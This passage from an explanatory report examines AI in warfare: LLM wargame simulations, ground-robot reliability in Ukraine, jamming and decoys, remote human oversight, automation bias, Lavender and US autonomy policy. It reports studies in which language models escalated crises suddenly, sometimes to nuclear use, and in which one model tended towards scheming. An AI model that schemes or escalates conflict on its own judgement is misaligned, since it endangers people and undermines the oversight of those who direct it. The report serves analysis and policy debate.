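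Even without a faster rival, leaders may act 12 minutes sooner instead of using the saved time to think. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) points out that leaders in a crisis often need to slow things down so that tempers can cool, and to imagine how the situation looks to the opponent. Finding objects in video sooner does not help them do either.

#### What wargames have tested

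*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a wargame with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. Each team advised the American president during a fictional crisis near Taiwan, in which many small Chinese militia boats faced a US carrier group. The teams had to set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers told some teams that the weapon was highly accurate and others that it was less accurate, and also varied how well trained its crew was.

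Neither accuracy nor training had a statistically significant effect on what the teams chose. This is worrying, because sensible rules for a weapon should depend on how often it makes mistakes. But each of the four combinations had only about 12 teams, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

In the second half of the game, the weapon misfired and caused casualties among the Chinese militia, regardless of what the team had recommended. Some teams then faced a China that wanted to escalate, and others faced one that wanted to keep the status quo. The experts made different choices depending on China's behaviour. This gives some support to the hope that a clearer view of an opponent's intentions would lead to better decisions, though those intentions are hard to see in a real crisis.

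The experiment didn't vary how long teams had to decide, so it can't show whether haste causes escalation. To find out, researchers could give teams the same warning with different deadlines and make some of the warnings false. They could then count how many teams attacked in response to a false warning at each deadline, and test whether better sensor data reduced that number when the deadline was short.

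Lamparth and colleagues also had three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, simulate the teams. The models matched the humans on roughly half of the 21 possible actions. All three were more inclined than the humans to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to use the AI weapon for automated targeting. Whether the instructions described the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, so these simulations were a poor guide to how real people would argue.

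Other simulations let models make the decisions themselves. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, five models played countries in a 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions ranging from negotiation to starting a conflict. According to the summary in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, all five were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes nuclear, and their decisions followed no predictable pattern. These models are now old. No army is known to let a language model decide on war, so the findings matter more for models that advise people who are short of time.

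Newer models differ from one another too. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Claude managed escalation much as skilled human leaders do, while OpenAI's GPT tended towards optimism and Google's Gemini towards scheming. The advice a headquarters gets may therefore depend on which company's model it uses. A former technology chief for Maven says its language models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions and develop courses of action. Until now Claude has done this work, but CSIS reports that the Pentagon ordered its suppliers to remove Claude from their products after a contract dispute in 2026. It isn't clear which model will replace it.

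## Reliability when an enemy is trying to make the machine fail

A ground robot may stop on a supply road because an old power line has wound round its tracks, because snow has covered the road its software learned to follow, or because a Russian jammer has cut its control link. The operator may see the same frozen picture in each case.

Reliability is the probability that a system does its task under stated conditions for a stated time. Cables and debris caught in a robot's tracks cause ordinary breakdowns. In an article for CEPA, an American think tank, "Eugene", who commands a robot company in Ukraine's 92nd Assault Brigade, describes these as the simple cases. Such breakdowns happen at a fairly steady rate, so a unit that records enough runs can predict roughly how many of the next hundred will fail.

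Snow is an unfamiliar condition, meaning that the software receives data unlike its training data. A success rate measured on dry roads is a poor guide to performance on snowy ones, though testing in more places and seasons can supply the missing evidence. Test results for motors and tracks are limited in a similar way. Bidochko reports that Ukrainian robots that do well on test ranges often first encounter their hardest terrain in combat.

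A past success rate is a much weaker guide to deliberate interference, such as jamming, than to mechanical failure, because the enemy reacts to success. Suppose a robot completes 90 of its first 100 runs along a road. A Russian drone unit then notices the traffic and moves in, and the robot completes only 40 of the next 100. The average of 65% describes neither period. A statistical margin of error based on the first 100 runs wouldn't have predicted the drop, because it accounts for chance only if conditions stay the same. The enemy also has the most reason to attack the most important deliveries, whereas a worn bearing is no more likely to fail on those runs.

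Something similar happened around Kostiantynivka, a city in the Donetsk region. By August 2025, the arrival of Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit, had forced Ukrainian brigades there to rethink their supply runs, according to a Kyiv Independent report cited by Kirichenko. *Road to the kill zone* (Korovaynyi and Farrell, 2026) reports that in spring 2026 drones spotted and struck ground robots near the city "more often than not", and that Ukrainian troops often had to go back to carrying supplies on foot.

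### Four things that have to go right

To finish a supply run, a robot has to keep its control link, cross the terrain, avoid being hit and not break down. The table gives each of these an invented probability and multiplies them.

| | Ordinary run | Jamming | Jamming that also doubles the journey time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link holds | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Robot gets across the terrain | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
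| Nothing hits it | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Machinery keeps working | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Chance of success | 62% | 34% | 27% |

On the ordinary run no single figure looks alarming, but more than a third of the runs fail.

Multiplying the figures gives the right answer only if each one is the chance that a robot gets past one obstacle once it has got past the others. In practice, people estimate the figures separately, and the obstacles affect one another. A robot that loses its link stops, which makes it easier to hit, and even if the link comes back, it has spent longer on the road. In the last column the journey takes twice as long, so the robot has to survive the same danger twice (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64).

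The error can also go the other way, because conditions that hinder a robot can also protect it. A wood that blocks the radio signal may hide the robot from drones. Darkness makes driving harder, but the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reports that crews often run their robots at night because the robots are harder to find then.

It is hard to tell why robots are lost, because jamming and drone strikes can both contribute to the same loss. A soldier in the 3rd Assault Brigade who goes by "El Greco" told Kirichenko that Russian FPV drones account for about 75% to 80% of robot losses and jamming for very few. But if jamming strands a robot and a drone destroys it an hour later, the crew will probably record the loss as a drone strike. So although his figure is good evidence that drones destroy most of the robots that are lost, it is much weaker evidence that jamming plays little part.

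### From 3% to 95%

Eugene's company lost two robots in 60 missions, one to operator error and one to an FPV drone, according to The Strategist's *Ground robots are transforming battle-casualty evacuation in Ukraine*. A Ukrainian officer quoted by the Lowy Institute said that in some conditions, Russian drones and rough terrain stop robots from reaching their destination four times out of five.

These figures count different things, because a robot that turns back at a crater with its load still on board has failed its mission but has not been lost. Sixty missions is also a small sample. Even if conditions in the war stayed the same, two losses in 60 would be consistent with a true loss rate anywhere between about 0.4% and 11.5%.

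Conditions probably explain more of the gap, and Eugene's own experience shows how much they can vary. He once helped another unit by navigating for a robot carrying a casualty. The unit relied entirely on Starlink, and he told CEPA that the connection dropped every five metres, which would be some 340 times over the 1.7-kilometre trip. The trip took two and a half hours, all inside the kill zone. He thought that 95 out of 100 such missions would fail, though that is a rough guess based on a single trip. His own company, by contrast, writes software to reduce delays, and the robot it used for deliveries can switch automatically among 16 connection points.

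Training may also account for some of the difference. Euromaidan Press reports that many units are getting their first ground robots without much idea of how to use them.

Other figures are counts of robots lost, not loss rates. Maksym Vasylchenko, who runs the robot manufacturer Tencore, said in late 2025 that one brigade had reported losing two to five robots a day. The loss rate would be 10% to 25% per mission if that brigade ran 20 missions a day, but 2% to 5% if it ran 100. A platoon commander quoted in UNIAN's *The world's first unmanned combat mission* mentions three or four robots destroyed in a week, also without giving the number of missions.

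Deccan Herald's *Killer robots* reports that most ground robots last about 24 hours before their batteries die or the enemy destroys them. A robot with a dead battery can be used again if someone can reach it to recharge it, but a destroyed one can't. A soldier quoted by the Lowy Institute said one Termit supply robot made 18 trips in a month and spent 88.5 hours on the move.

### The assault near Lyman

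An attack with 28 armed robots in autumn 2026 is the largest reported failure of ground robots in the war, though almost everything known about it comes from the Russian side. Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026) relays a Russian military channel's account that 18 of the robots carried a pair of anti-tank launchers each, two had automatic grenade launchers, and eight carried explosives to detonate with the vehicle. The channel claims that Russian reconnaissance spotted the robots and that drones beat back the attack. Other pro-Russian sources say all 28 were destroyed. A Ukrainian website, using Russian material, dates the clash to 28 October. By 6 November the Ukrainian command had not confirmed the attack, and it was unclear whether infantry or aerial drones had taken part.

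If the Russians did stop all 28 robots, a shared cause is far more likely than separate bad luck for each one. If each robot had only a one-in-five chance of getting through, as in the worst conditions that the Ukrainian officer described, and each robot's fate was independent of the others', all 28 would fail in only about one attack in 500. Russian sources quoted in Adevărul's *Ucraina a lansat primul atac mecanizat cu roboți din istorie* suggest that the cause was a lack of air cover, which let drones attack the robots freely once someone had noticed them.

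Counting every destroyed robot as a failure may overstate how many failed, because eight of the robots were built to blow themselves up. In September, operators from the same corps had also fired launchers from robots and then detonated the robots inside Russian fortifications.

That September operation in the same sector, known as Vivaldi, went much better. The corps says it used electronic warfare to limit Russian drones during the advance. In *Vivaldi counteroffensive advanced after Ukraine took Russia's drones out of the fight*, Zoria (2026) reports that armoured vehicles reached heavy Russian fortifications without coming under drone attack. Analysts at the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, took this as a sign that Ukraine had the advantage in drones. The enemy's ability to fly drones seems to have mattered more than whether the vehicles had crews.

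Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, argues that the defeat won't matter much because Ukraine is producing tens of thousands of ground robots and a later wave could succeed. He has a point about the cost, since 28 robots at the average price of about $30,000 would be worth about $840,000, and a failed assault by 28 soldiers would have been far worse. But another 28 robots sent in the same way would probably meet the same drones. More robots would help most if the next attack also had air cover, or jamming to keep Russian drones away.

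### Russia's losses

Russian ground robots are vulnerable too. Ukraine's Defence Ministry says its aerial drones destroyed or disabled 4,073 of them between January and late November 2026. Specialists at Brave1, the government's defence innovation cluster, checked a video of every hit, according to LB.ua's *Сили оборони уразили понад 4000 ворожих НРК від початку року* (2026). The General Staff's total for the whole war is lower, at 3,213 on 23 November, according to LB.ua's *Армія РФ вчора втратила майже 2500 солдатів* (2026).

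The two counts conflict less than they seem to. The General Staff's first figure for ground robots, published on 3 May, was 1,306, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine just added a new line to its Russian-losses ledger* (2026). The General Staff has added 1,907 since then. The ministry's monthly figures for almost the same period, listed in Фраза's *Українські військові уразили понад 4000 російських наземних роботів* (2026), add up to 2,882. So the General Staff counts about two robots for every three that the ministry counts. Different definitions could easily explain that gap, since the ministry includes disabled robots, which a Russian crew might repair and send out again.

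If the same ratio held from January to April, the General Staff would have counted about 790 of the ministry's 1,191 hits in those months. That would leave roughly 500 robots for 2022 to 2025, which is plausible if Russia used few in those years. This is a reconstruction, and neither the General Staff nor the ministry has published one.

Neither count gives a loss rate, because Russia doesn't publish how many trips its robots make. Monthly hits fell from 511 in August to 466 in October. Russia may have sent fewer robots or protected them better, or Ukrainian pilots may have been looking elsewhere.

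The ministry also claims that these losses force Russia to use scarce armoured vehicles or soldiers for supply runs, adding to its casualties. The return to supply runs on foot near Kostiantynivka shows that this can happen, but the ministry gives no count of Russian supply trips. An army that loses its robots may also have other machines it can use. Dmitry Steshin, a Russian war correspondent, claims that one Russian unit burned 101 Ukrainian supply robots and that the Ukrainians then switched to heavy drones. His number is unverified, but the switch is believable because heavy drones already supply some Ukrainian positions. Destroying a robot puts a soldier on the road only when no other machine can do the job and the delivery can't wait.

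### Keeping the link

Most remedies for jamming use a different connection or add a second one. Jamming doesn't affect a fibre-optic cable, and Kirichenko reports that units increasingly use cables for robots that carry explosives to a target. The cable's main weakness is that it can be cut. This matters less for a robot on a one-way trip than for a supply robot, which has to drive back over ground where shelling or its own tracks may have cut the cable.

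Relays extend radio range. In a mesh network, each radio passes on the others' signals, so a message can go round a hill or a broken station. Eugene's company usually gets about 7 kilometres from its mesh, or up to 30 if a small aircraft carries a transmitter. Many early robots had a control range of only two to five kilometres, while routes now run to 15 or 20, so without relays they couldn't finish the trip. But a relay is another machine that needs power and a crew, and the enemy can shoot it down. The aircraft is also easier to see than the robot.

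Switching between links helps when the links fail for different reasons. In the jamming example, the link has a 50% chance of holding. Adding a second, independent link with the same chance would give a 75% chance that at least one holds, and would raise the mission's chance of success from 34% to 51%.

However, links are often less independent than they look. A Starlink terminal uses GPS to find its position before connecting to a satellite, so jamming GPS can cut off both the robot's navigation and its control link. Bidochko writes that since mid-2026 Russia has also fielded systems that jam the satellite frequencies Starlink terminals use. These systems are aimed at drones flying far behind the front, but they affect any ground robot on the same connection. Even without jamming, Starlink's upload speed is often too low for continuous video from an armed robot.

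Operators can navigate without satellites by watching video from a small drone overhead and steering by trees, towers and roads, which Eugene compares to orienteering. This needs no AI, but it needs a second machine in the air, a second working link and reasonable visibility.

### Driving without the link

The more ambitious remedy is software that keeps the robot driving when its link to the operator fails. The best-known attempt is the Lava regiment's run over a pre-scanned 20-kilometre route, announced in October 2026.

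In the four-part example, software that needed no link would raise the chance of success under jamming from 34% to 68%. If the software made a disabling mistake on one run in ten, the chance of success would be 62%, the same as on an ordinary run. That improvement would probably be the most valuable thing AI does for a supply robot. The robot would still fail more than a third of the time, mainly because drones would still hit it.

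The operator of Lava's system had to drive the robot for 1.4 kilometres of the route, and a jammer covering that stretch could have stranded it. One successful run can't show that autonomous ground systems are ready for real combat conditions, although the battalion's commander says it did. Software that fails half the time could easily succeed on its first attempt, and a unit has little reason to announce its failures. The regiment's account, as relayed in Censor.NET's *93% of route without operator*, mentions no jamming during the run, so it isn't known whether the software had to cope with a lost link.

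The regiment expects to use the system for evacuation next. It would make sense to have the software drive a few hundred loads of batteries first, on roads where the Russians know about it and are trying to stop it.

For now, most machines described as autonomous follow a set path or steer around simple obstacles. The head of Ark Robotics, a robot manufacturer, estimates that at most 1% of systems used in combat are truly autonomous.

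### Fooling the sensors

Deception can be worse than jamming because the machine keeps operating as normal. When an enemy jams satellite navigation, the robot loses its position and the software can respond by stopping. If the enemy instead *spoofs* the navigation by sending false signals that look real, the robot may drive into a minefield.

Decoys exploit image recognition in a similar way. Suppose a detector finds nine out of ten tanks and almost never raises a false alarm. With ten real tanks, it produces nine alerts, and nearly every alert is correct. If the enemy adds 40 inflatable tanks that the software mistakes for real ones nine times out of ten, it produces 45 alerts, of which only nine, or one in five, are for real tanks. The detector still finds real tanks as well as before, but people have to check every alert more closely, which uses up some of the time the software saved.

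Camouflage instead makes the software miss targets, and these errors are harder to notice. If netting halves the number of tanks the software finds, the operator sees fewer tanks on the screen and may conclude that the enemy has left.

Fog, rain, snow and darkness also make detectors less accurate, because they hide the edges and colours that recognition depends on. Soldiers using Maven noticed that accuracy dropped when the weather changed. Unfamiliar images can also reduce accuracy. In both 2026 tests of mine detectors, the software missed far more mines when the images came from a new source.

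Nobody in those two tests was trying to beat the software. An opponent who has captured a robot, or watched enough of them, can try different nets and decoys until one works and then use it everywhere. The average result across many test pictures therefore overstates how well the software would do in a war. A better test would give a team a few weeks and a modest budget to fool the detector, and report how well the detector did against the team's best attempt.

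People can fall for decoys too. According to Kirichenko, Ukraine's 100th Mechanised Brigade used one ground robot as a decoy near Kostiantynivka while another reportedly carried 300 kilograms of explosives into the back of a building where eight Russian soldiers were sheltering.

### When failure is harmless

Even an unreliable robot can save lives by doing dangerous work in a person's place. RAND points out that when the enemy destroys a ground robot, its operator survives. A supply robot that fails two times in three may be expensive and a nuisance without endangering anyone.

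How far this holds depends on what people do after a failure. In the invented supply-run example, expected casualties were 0.04 for each run by two soldiers, 0.04 for each trip to recover a stuck robot and 0.002 among the operators for each robot run. The next table combines these figures with the success rates to show expected casualties per successful delivery, with and without jamming.

| For each successful delivery | 62% success | 34% success |
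|---|---|---|
| Robot runs needed, on average | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| Failed runs | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| Expected casualties if nobody fetches failed robots | 0.003 | 0.006 |
| Expected casualties if soldiers fetch every one | 0.028 | 0.083 |
| Expected casualties if soldiers carry the load instead | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Even under jamming, using a robot is much safer than sending soldiers if nobody recovers the robots that fail. If soldiers recover every failed robot, using robots still reduces the danger on ordinary runs but doubles it under jamming. The figures for full recovery assume that there is something left to recover, which often won't be true after a drone strike.

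Dagens' *Ukrainian troops risk their lives to recover disabled battlefield robots* describes troops from the 25th Airborne Brigade retrieving robots near Pokrovsk. The brigade called the machines "brothers-in-arms" and said it doesn't leave them in the grey zone between the two sides. Soldiers could easily die recovering robots that aren't worth the risk. Eugene's company has a better method, which is to send "Mr. Hook", a Termit with a hook welded to it. It dragged back a stranded robot that weighed nearly 270 kilograms with its load. If it had failed, the company would have lost two robots but no people.

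A robot that fails while carrying a casualty puts that person in danger. The Strategist notes that soldiers can't risk riding on a robot that may lose its link and leave them exposed to drones, and some of the wounded refuse to get on. Whether the ride is worth the risk depends on the alternative. Wounded soldiers in Eugene's sector wait a week on average for evacuation, and some have died waiting. In one case a drone killed the driver of an armoured vehicle sent to fetch a casualty, and later attempts to reach the same soldier injured six more people. A robot with a poor chance of getting through may still be the best option, but the casualty needs to know how likely it is to fail.

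A robot can also endanger the people it reaches. Near Kostiantynivka, one brought supplies to a wounded Ukrainian who was hiding with two Russian prisoners, but it apparently gave away their shelter. Dagens reports that Russian forces soon detected the movement and attacked with artillery and FPV drones, and that a drone strike killed one of the prisoners.

Failure also matters when troops depend on what the robot carries. If a trench is almost out of water and the robot doesn't arrive, someone has to carry the water in on foot and face the danger the robot was meant to remove. The unit can send spare robots. If each has a 34% chance of getting through and they fail independently, three robots have a 71% chance of delivering at least one load. The losses near Lyman suggest that robots in a convoy on one road don't fail independently, so they should take different routes at different times.

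The designer of an armed robot has to decide in advance what it does when the link to its operator fails. If it stops firing, the enemy can walk past it, and any soldiers relying on it to guard their flank are exposed. If it keeps firing under its own software, nobody can call it off when a wounded man or a returning patrol comes into view.

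## Human oversight when the human is far away

A soldier standing beside an armed robot can see a friendly patrol returning and switch the robot off. An operator ten kilometres away needs a working control link to do either. Moving the operator out of danger therefore makes supervision depend on the link, which is least reliable where the danger is greatest, because the enemy places its jammers near the fighting and the robot is often near the limit of its radio range when it gets there.

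A link's average uptime can overstate how often an operator can be reached when a decision needs a person. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the link works 98% of the time on the quiet nine-tenths of a route and 50% of the time on the last tenth. Its average uptime is about 93%. But if nine in ten of the decisions that need a person come up on the last tenth, the operator is connected for only about 55% of them.

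### When the link fails

If a remotely driven cart without navigation software loses contact with its operator, it can only stop. Autonomy gives its designer more options, but each has its own hazard.

| Behaviour | Where it makes sense | Main hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and wait | A supply robot on an otherwise empty road | Drones find it easily, and any casualty on board lies under fire |
| Return | A route that was clear a few minutes ago | The robot may lead the enemy to its operators, and the trench gets no supplies |
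| Continue the route | A short gap in the signal | Nobody can correct a wrong turn or stop the robot for people on the road |
| Continue to use a weapon | A target that a person has already chosen, with nobody else nearby | Nobody can call off the attack |

Stopping is the natural choice for most civilian machines, because they are harmless when they stand still. A designer can also combine the options, for example by having the robot drive back to where it last had a signal and wait there. That shortens the time out of contact but requires the robot to find its own way, possibly while the enemy is jamming satellite navigation too.

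The European Defence Agency describes a hypothetical pilot whose drone can finish an attack by itself if it loses its link. Its software can't distinguish friend from foe, since both armies use similar vehicles and the drone has little computing power. She therefore keeps the autonomous mode off while she flies over her own troops, where losing the link is common. Near the target she switches it on and has to confirm both the mode and the vehicle. Once the video cuts out, she can't abort. The agency concludes that people must settle the rules of engagement and the recovery actions beforehand, which it calls a "human-before-the-loop" approach.

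One of those rules should cover what the drone does if dust hides the vehicle. If the drone searches for the same vehicle, it is still carrying out the pilot's decision, but if it picks another, the software has made a new decision that no person has seen.

The time since the last human decision also matters. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers its final 300 metres in about 11 seconds, and the scene is unlikely to change much in that time. An armed robot that keeps guarding a field for six hours after losing its link has far more time to encounter someone its operator never considered.

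### Three conditions for oversight

Oversight works only if the person can see what matters, has time to act, and can stop the machine. Researchers have reached similar conclusions in different ways. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes a control loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, in which a failure at any point can cause people to lose control. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) argues that an overseer needs enough understanding to recognise a problem and enough power to act on it. It warns that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but unable to do so.

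| | Supply robot | Armed robot | Machine-generated target list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the person see what matters? | Mostly, though video hides holes and slopes | Often not, because a figure on a screen may be anyone | Only what the file contains |
| Is there time to act? | Usually, since the robot can wait | Yes if it waits for approval, hardly any if it fires unless stopped | As much as the headquarters allows |
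| Can the person stop it? | Yes, and the robot can stop by itself if the link fails | Only before the shot, and only while the link works | Yes, by rejecting the target |

The supply robot is the best suited to remote supervision. Its supervisor may still be too slow to catch a wrong turn, but on most of the route the worst outcome is the loss of the robot and its load. This assessment changes if the robot is carrying a wounded soldier, because stopping is then no longer safe.

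Human oversight of an armed robot depends heavily on whether the robot needs the operator's permission to fire or fires unless she vetoes it. Suppose the software fires two seconds after it detects a figure, and sending the video to the operator and her command back takes half a second in total. An operator with a veto then has a second and a half to recognise a comrade and press a button. She is formally on the loop, but few people could do this reliably, and nobody could do it for hours.

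The veto also fails when the link fails, because the command to stop has to travel over it. It is safer for the operator's station to keep sending a permission that expires after a few seconds, so that the weapon locks when no fresh permission arrives. The drawback is that the enemy can then disarm the robot by jamming the link.

The person reviewing the target list sits at a desk with a good connection and can reject any name, so distance causes none of these problems for her. Her oversight may still be the weakest of the three if the file contains little information and she has no time to look for more.

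### Twenty seconds for each name

The best-known account of this problem concerns Lavender, a system Israel reportedly used in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published the testimony of six Israeli intelligence officers in +972 Magazine and Local Call. According to them, Lavender rated how likely each person was to be a militant and at its peak marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. They said the army approved its wide use after a check of several hundred names found it right about 90% of the time, and did not require staff to examine why it had chosen a person. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

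If one in ten names on the list was wrong, 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking the target's sex would have removed women but left every wrongly listed man on the list. According to the officers, the reviewers could stop a strike, but the other two conditions were not met.

The army could in principle have spent more time on each name. Reviewing 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. Half an hour each would take 18,500 hours, or 46 working days for a team of 50. The army would have had to accept a slower campaign or a shorter list.

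The Israeli military rejected this account, saying that it didn't use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the requirements of international law and military directives.

The two accounts conflict on what the software did. They conflict less than they seem to on the checking, because the military described its rules and the officers described what they did under pressure. Anonymous testimony can't establish how common the 20-second approvals were. A short approval can be adequate when someone else has already worked carefully on the file, but the officers' main charge is that often nobody had. Computer records of how long each file stayed open and what the reviewer looked at would be much better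 evidence than anything either side has published.

### What experiments show about checking machines

Lavender's reviewers worked under the pressure of a war, so their experience alone can't show how people normally check a machine's output. Controlled experiments can separate the effect of that pressure from other causes, though most use easier tasks with no lives at stake.

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Esin Kiris studied what happens when automation fails and a person has to take over. Participants made navigation decisions for a car trip with help from an expert system, an early kind of AI. The help had five levels, from none to a system that decided everything. When the system failed, people who had been under full automation took longer to make their next decision. They had perceived the facts about as well as people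 who worked manually, but understood them less well. These effects were smaller at intermediate levels of automation, which kept the person involved in choosing.

A supervisor whose robot suddenly signals for help may have the right picture on her screen and still need time to work out what it means. A better camera won't remove that delay. The experiment can't show how many seconds she would need on a supply road, because choosing a route in a laboratory is a much simpler job.

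Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested automation bias in a military setting in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave an answer, received advice from either a human analyst or an AI, and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

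Short introductory courses on AI might lead soldiers to trust the software too much. The study can't confirm this, because it compared people who already differed in their knowledge of AI and didn't measure how a course changed them. The participants were also members of the public, and trained soldiers may behave differently.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues simulated a drone operation in *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (2024). Participants briefly saw pictures, judged whether each showed an enemy or a civilian, and decided whether to strike. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants usually changed their minds, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%.

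Those participants couldn't go back and examine the picture, so deferring to a second opinion was somewhat reasonable. The result applies best to people who can't see what matters. An operator with a grainy image and no second camera may have little to go on except the software's output.

Researchers have more recently questioned whether adding a person improves a system at all. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two did alone. In response, Gaube and colleagues distinguish three jobs an overseer might have: taking over when the AI fails, catching its errors, or combining with it so well that the pair does better than either alone. The last is the most demanding, because the overseer has to overrule the AI when it is wrong and leave it alone when it is right. An army that has people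 review a target list should say which of these jobs it expects them to do and then test whether they can do it, for instance by adding known errors to the list and counting how many they catch.

Besides average accuracy, one reason to keep a person involved in a decision to kill is that people want somebody to be responsible for it. But being responsible doesn't make a reviewer any better at finding mistakes.

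### How many robots one person can supervise

Robotics researchers use a simple formula to estimate how many robots one person can look after, a limit they call fan-out:

number of robots = (time a robot can be left alone ÷ time each intervention takes) + 1

Suppose a robot can run by itself for ten minutes and then needs five minutes of a supervisor's attention. While it runs, she can give five minutes each to two others, so she can supervise three robots in total.

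If the robot can run alone for only one minute and still needs five minutes of attention, the answer is 1.2, which in practice means one robot with a little time to spare. If she took on a second, each robot would get five minutes of her attention in every ten, run alone for one minute and stand idle for four, perhaps in view of a drone.

The formula gives an upper limit because it assumes that the robots need help one at a time. One jammer can stop three robots at once, and the last waits ten minutes before the supervisor starts on it. The formula also leaves out the time she needs to understand a new situation, which Endsley and Kiris's results suggest could be substantial. If switching adds a minute to each intervention, the limit in the easier case falls from 3 to about 2.7, so she can properly supervise only two.

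How long a robot can be left alone also depends on where it is. A unit that bases its staffing on times measured in a quiet training area will have too few supervisors when most of its robots need help.

The Lava regiment's run shows how easily the number can mislead. Its software drove 93% of the route and the operator drove the rest. Dividing the software's distance by the operator's and adding one gives a limit of about 14 robots per operator. But if the operator had to watch the video throughout for mines and drones, the limit was one. A better measure for such trials would be the longest time the operator could safely look away.

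That time is close to zero for an armed robot that fires unless someone stops it, however well the robot drives. One person might supervise several armed robots that wait for approval before firing, but requests can arrive together, and the pressure to approve them quickly returns.

### Approve every action, or set limits beforehand

One response to these problems is to require a person to approve every use of force. This is the strictest form of *meaningful human control*, a phrase that has shaped international debate about autonomous weapons but has never had an agreed definition. Proposed definitions commonly include an operator who understands the weapon, enough time and means to intervene, thorough testing, and a clear framework of accountability. The United Nations expert group on these weapons now uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead.

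Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue that this approach doesn't suit war. Continuous control needs a continuous, high-capacity link, which an enemy will attack. Such control also slows the machine to human speed, which removes much of the reason for making it autonomous. They propose that people command machines the way many Western armies try to command junior officers. Under *mission command*, a superior states the purpose, the desired result and the acceptable risk, and the subordinate decides how to achieve that result. The machine would act by itself within bounds a human commander had set.

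The term "advance control directive" comes from S. Kate Devitt, who suggested in 2023 that commanders could write such directives for machines. She took the idea from medicine, where patients can leave instructions for when they can no longer speak for themselves. The comparison fits a lost link well because the commander, like the patient, can no longer give instructions.

A commander might limit an armed robot to a field of 200 by 300 metres, a period of six hours, vehicle targets only, and four shots. If the commander knows that no friendly vehicle or civilian will enter the field, those limits could protect people better than an exhausted operator watching poor video. They would protect people badly in a town, where too much could happen that the commander had not foreseen.

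The comparison with junior officers is weaker than it looks. A lieutenant ordered to hold the field knows, without being told, that his commander doesn't want him to shoot a crew climbing out of their vehicle to surrender, whereas software has only its limits and its training. Hepworth and colleagues include an assessment that mutual trust, one of the foundations of mission command, doesn't apply to machines, and that commander's intent and disciplined initiative apply only in part. They answer that a commander can still have confidence in a machine's tested behaviour. That is reasonable for situations that resemble the tests, but a surrender may not resemble them.

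Requiring a person to approve every action has an equally serious weakness, because the person can approve without properly considering the decision. Someone who spends 20 seconds on each name still technically complies with the rule. The rule also works only if the weapon locks when the link fails, and some of the rule's supporters may not have accepted the military disadvantage this creates.

While the link works, the two positions can be combined by limiting where and when the weapon may fire and also requiring a person to approve each shot. They differ most on what the weapon may do once the link is lost. Allowing it to fire for a short period after that could be defensible if the targets are vehicles in an empty field, but the case for locking it is much stronger if they are people, who can surrender or turn out to be civilians.

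Very fast attacks are a separate problem. A ship's crew can't approve each shot at a salvo of incoming missiles, so people set limits for the defensive system and supervise it. This can also go wrong, as in 2003, when American Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft.

### The American rule

The United States regulates these questions mainly through a Department of Defense directive that dates from 2012. The latest published edition is *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its central requirement is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

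The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. An official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", but CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* had already noted that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the department's policy. That paper was about the 2012 edition, and the 2023 edition kept its standard of appropriate human judgment.

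Its requirements cover parts of all three conditions. Weapons must give operators clear feedback on their status and clear procedures for switching functions off. They must also complete an attack within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. A weapon that can't do so must end the attack or ask the operator for further input, and if the link has failed, it must end the attack. But a weapon that can keep within its limits doesn't have to stop just because it has lost the link. In this respect the directive is closer to command through limits than to approval of every action.

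New autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. A weapon the department has already approved needs a new review if its algorithms, intended environment or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review, including supervised systems that fire at equipment to defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden attacks. Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt if they have no mode in which they are "intended to function" autonomously, so a weapon's classification can depend on its intended use as well as its capabilities.

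Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that officials can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". It also cites a department spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. This might mean the department was cautious about building such weapons, or that its definitions and exemptions let most of them avoid review.

Of the three machines in the earlier table, only the armed robot clearly falls under the directive. The directive excludes unarmed platforms, such as the supply robot. It also excludes systems that are not weapons, so it probably doesn't cover software that only produces a target list, even though the human check may be weakest there.

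#### What changed in 2026

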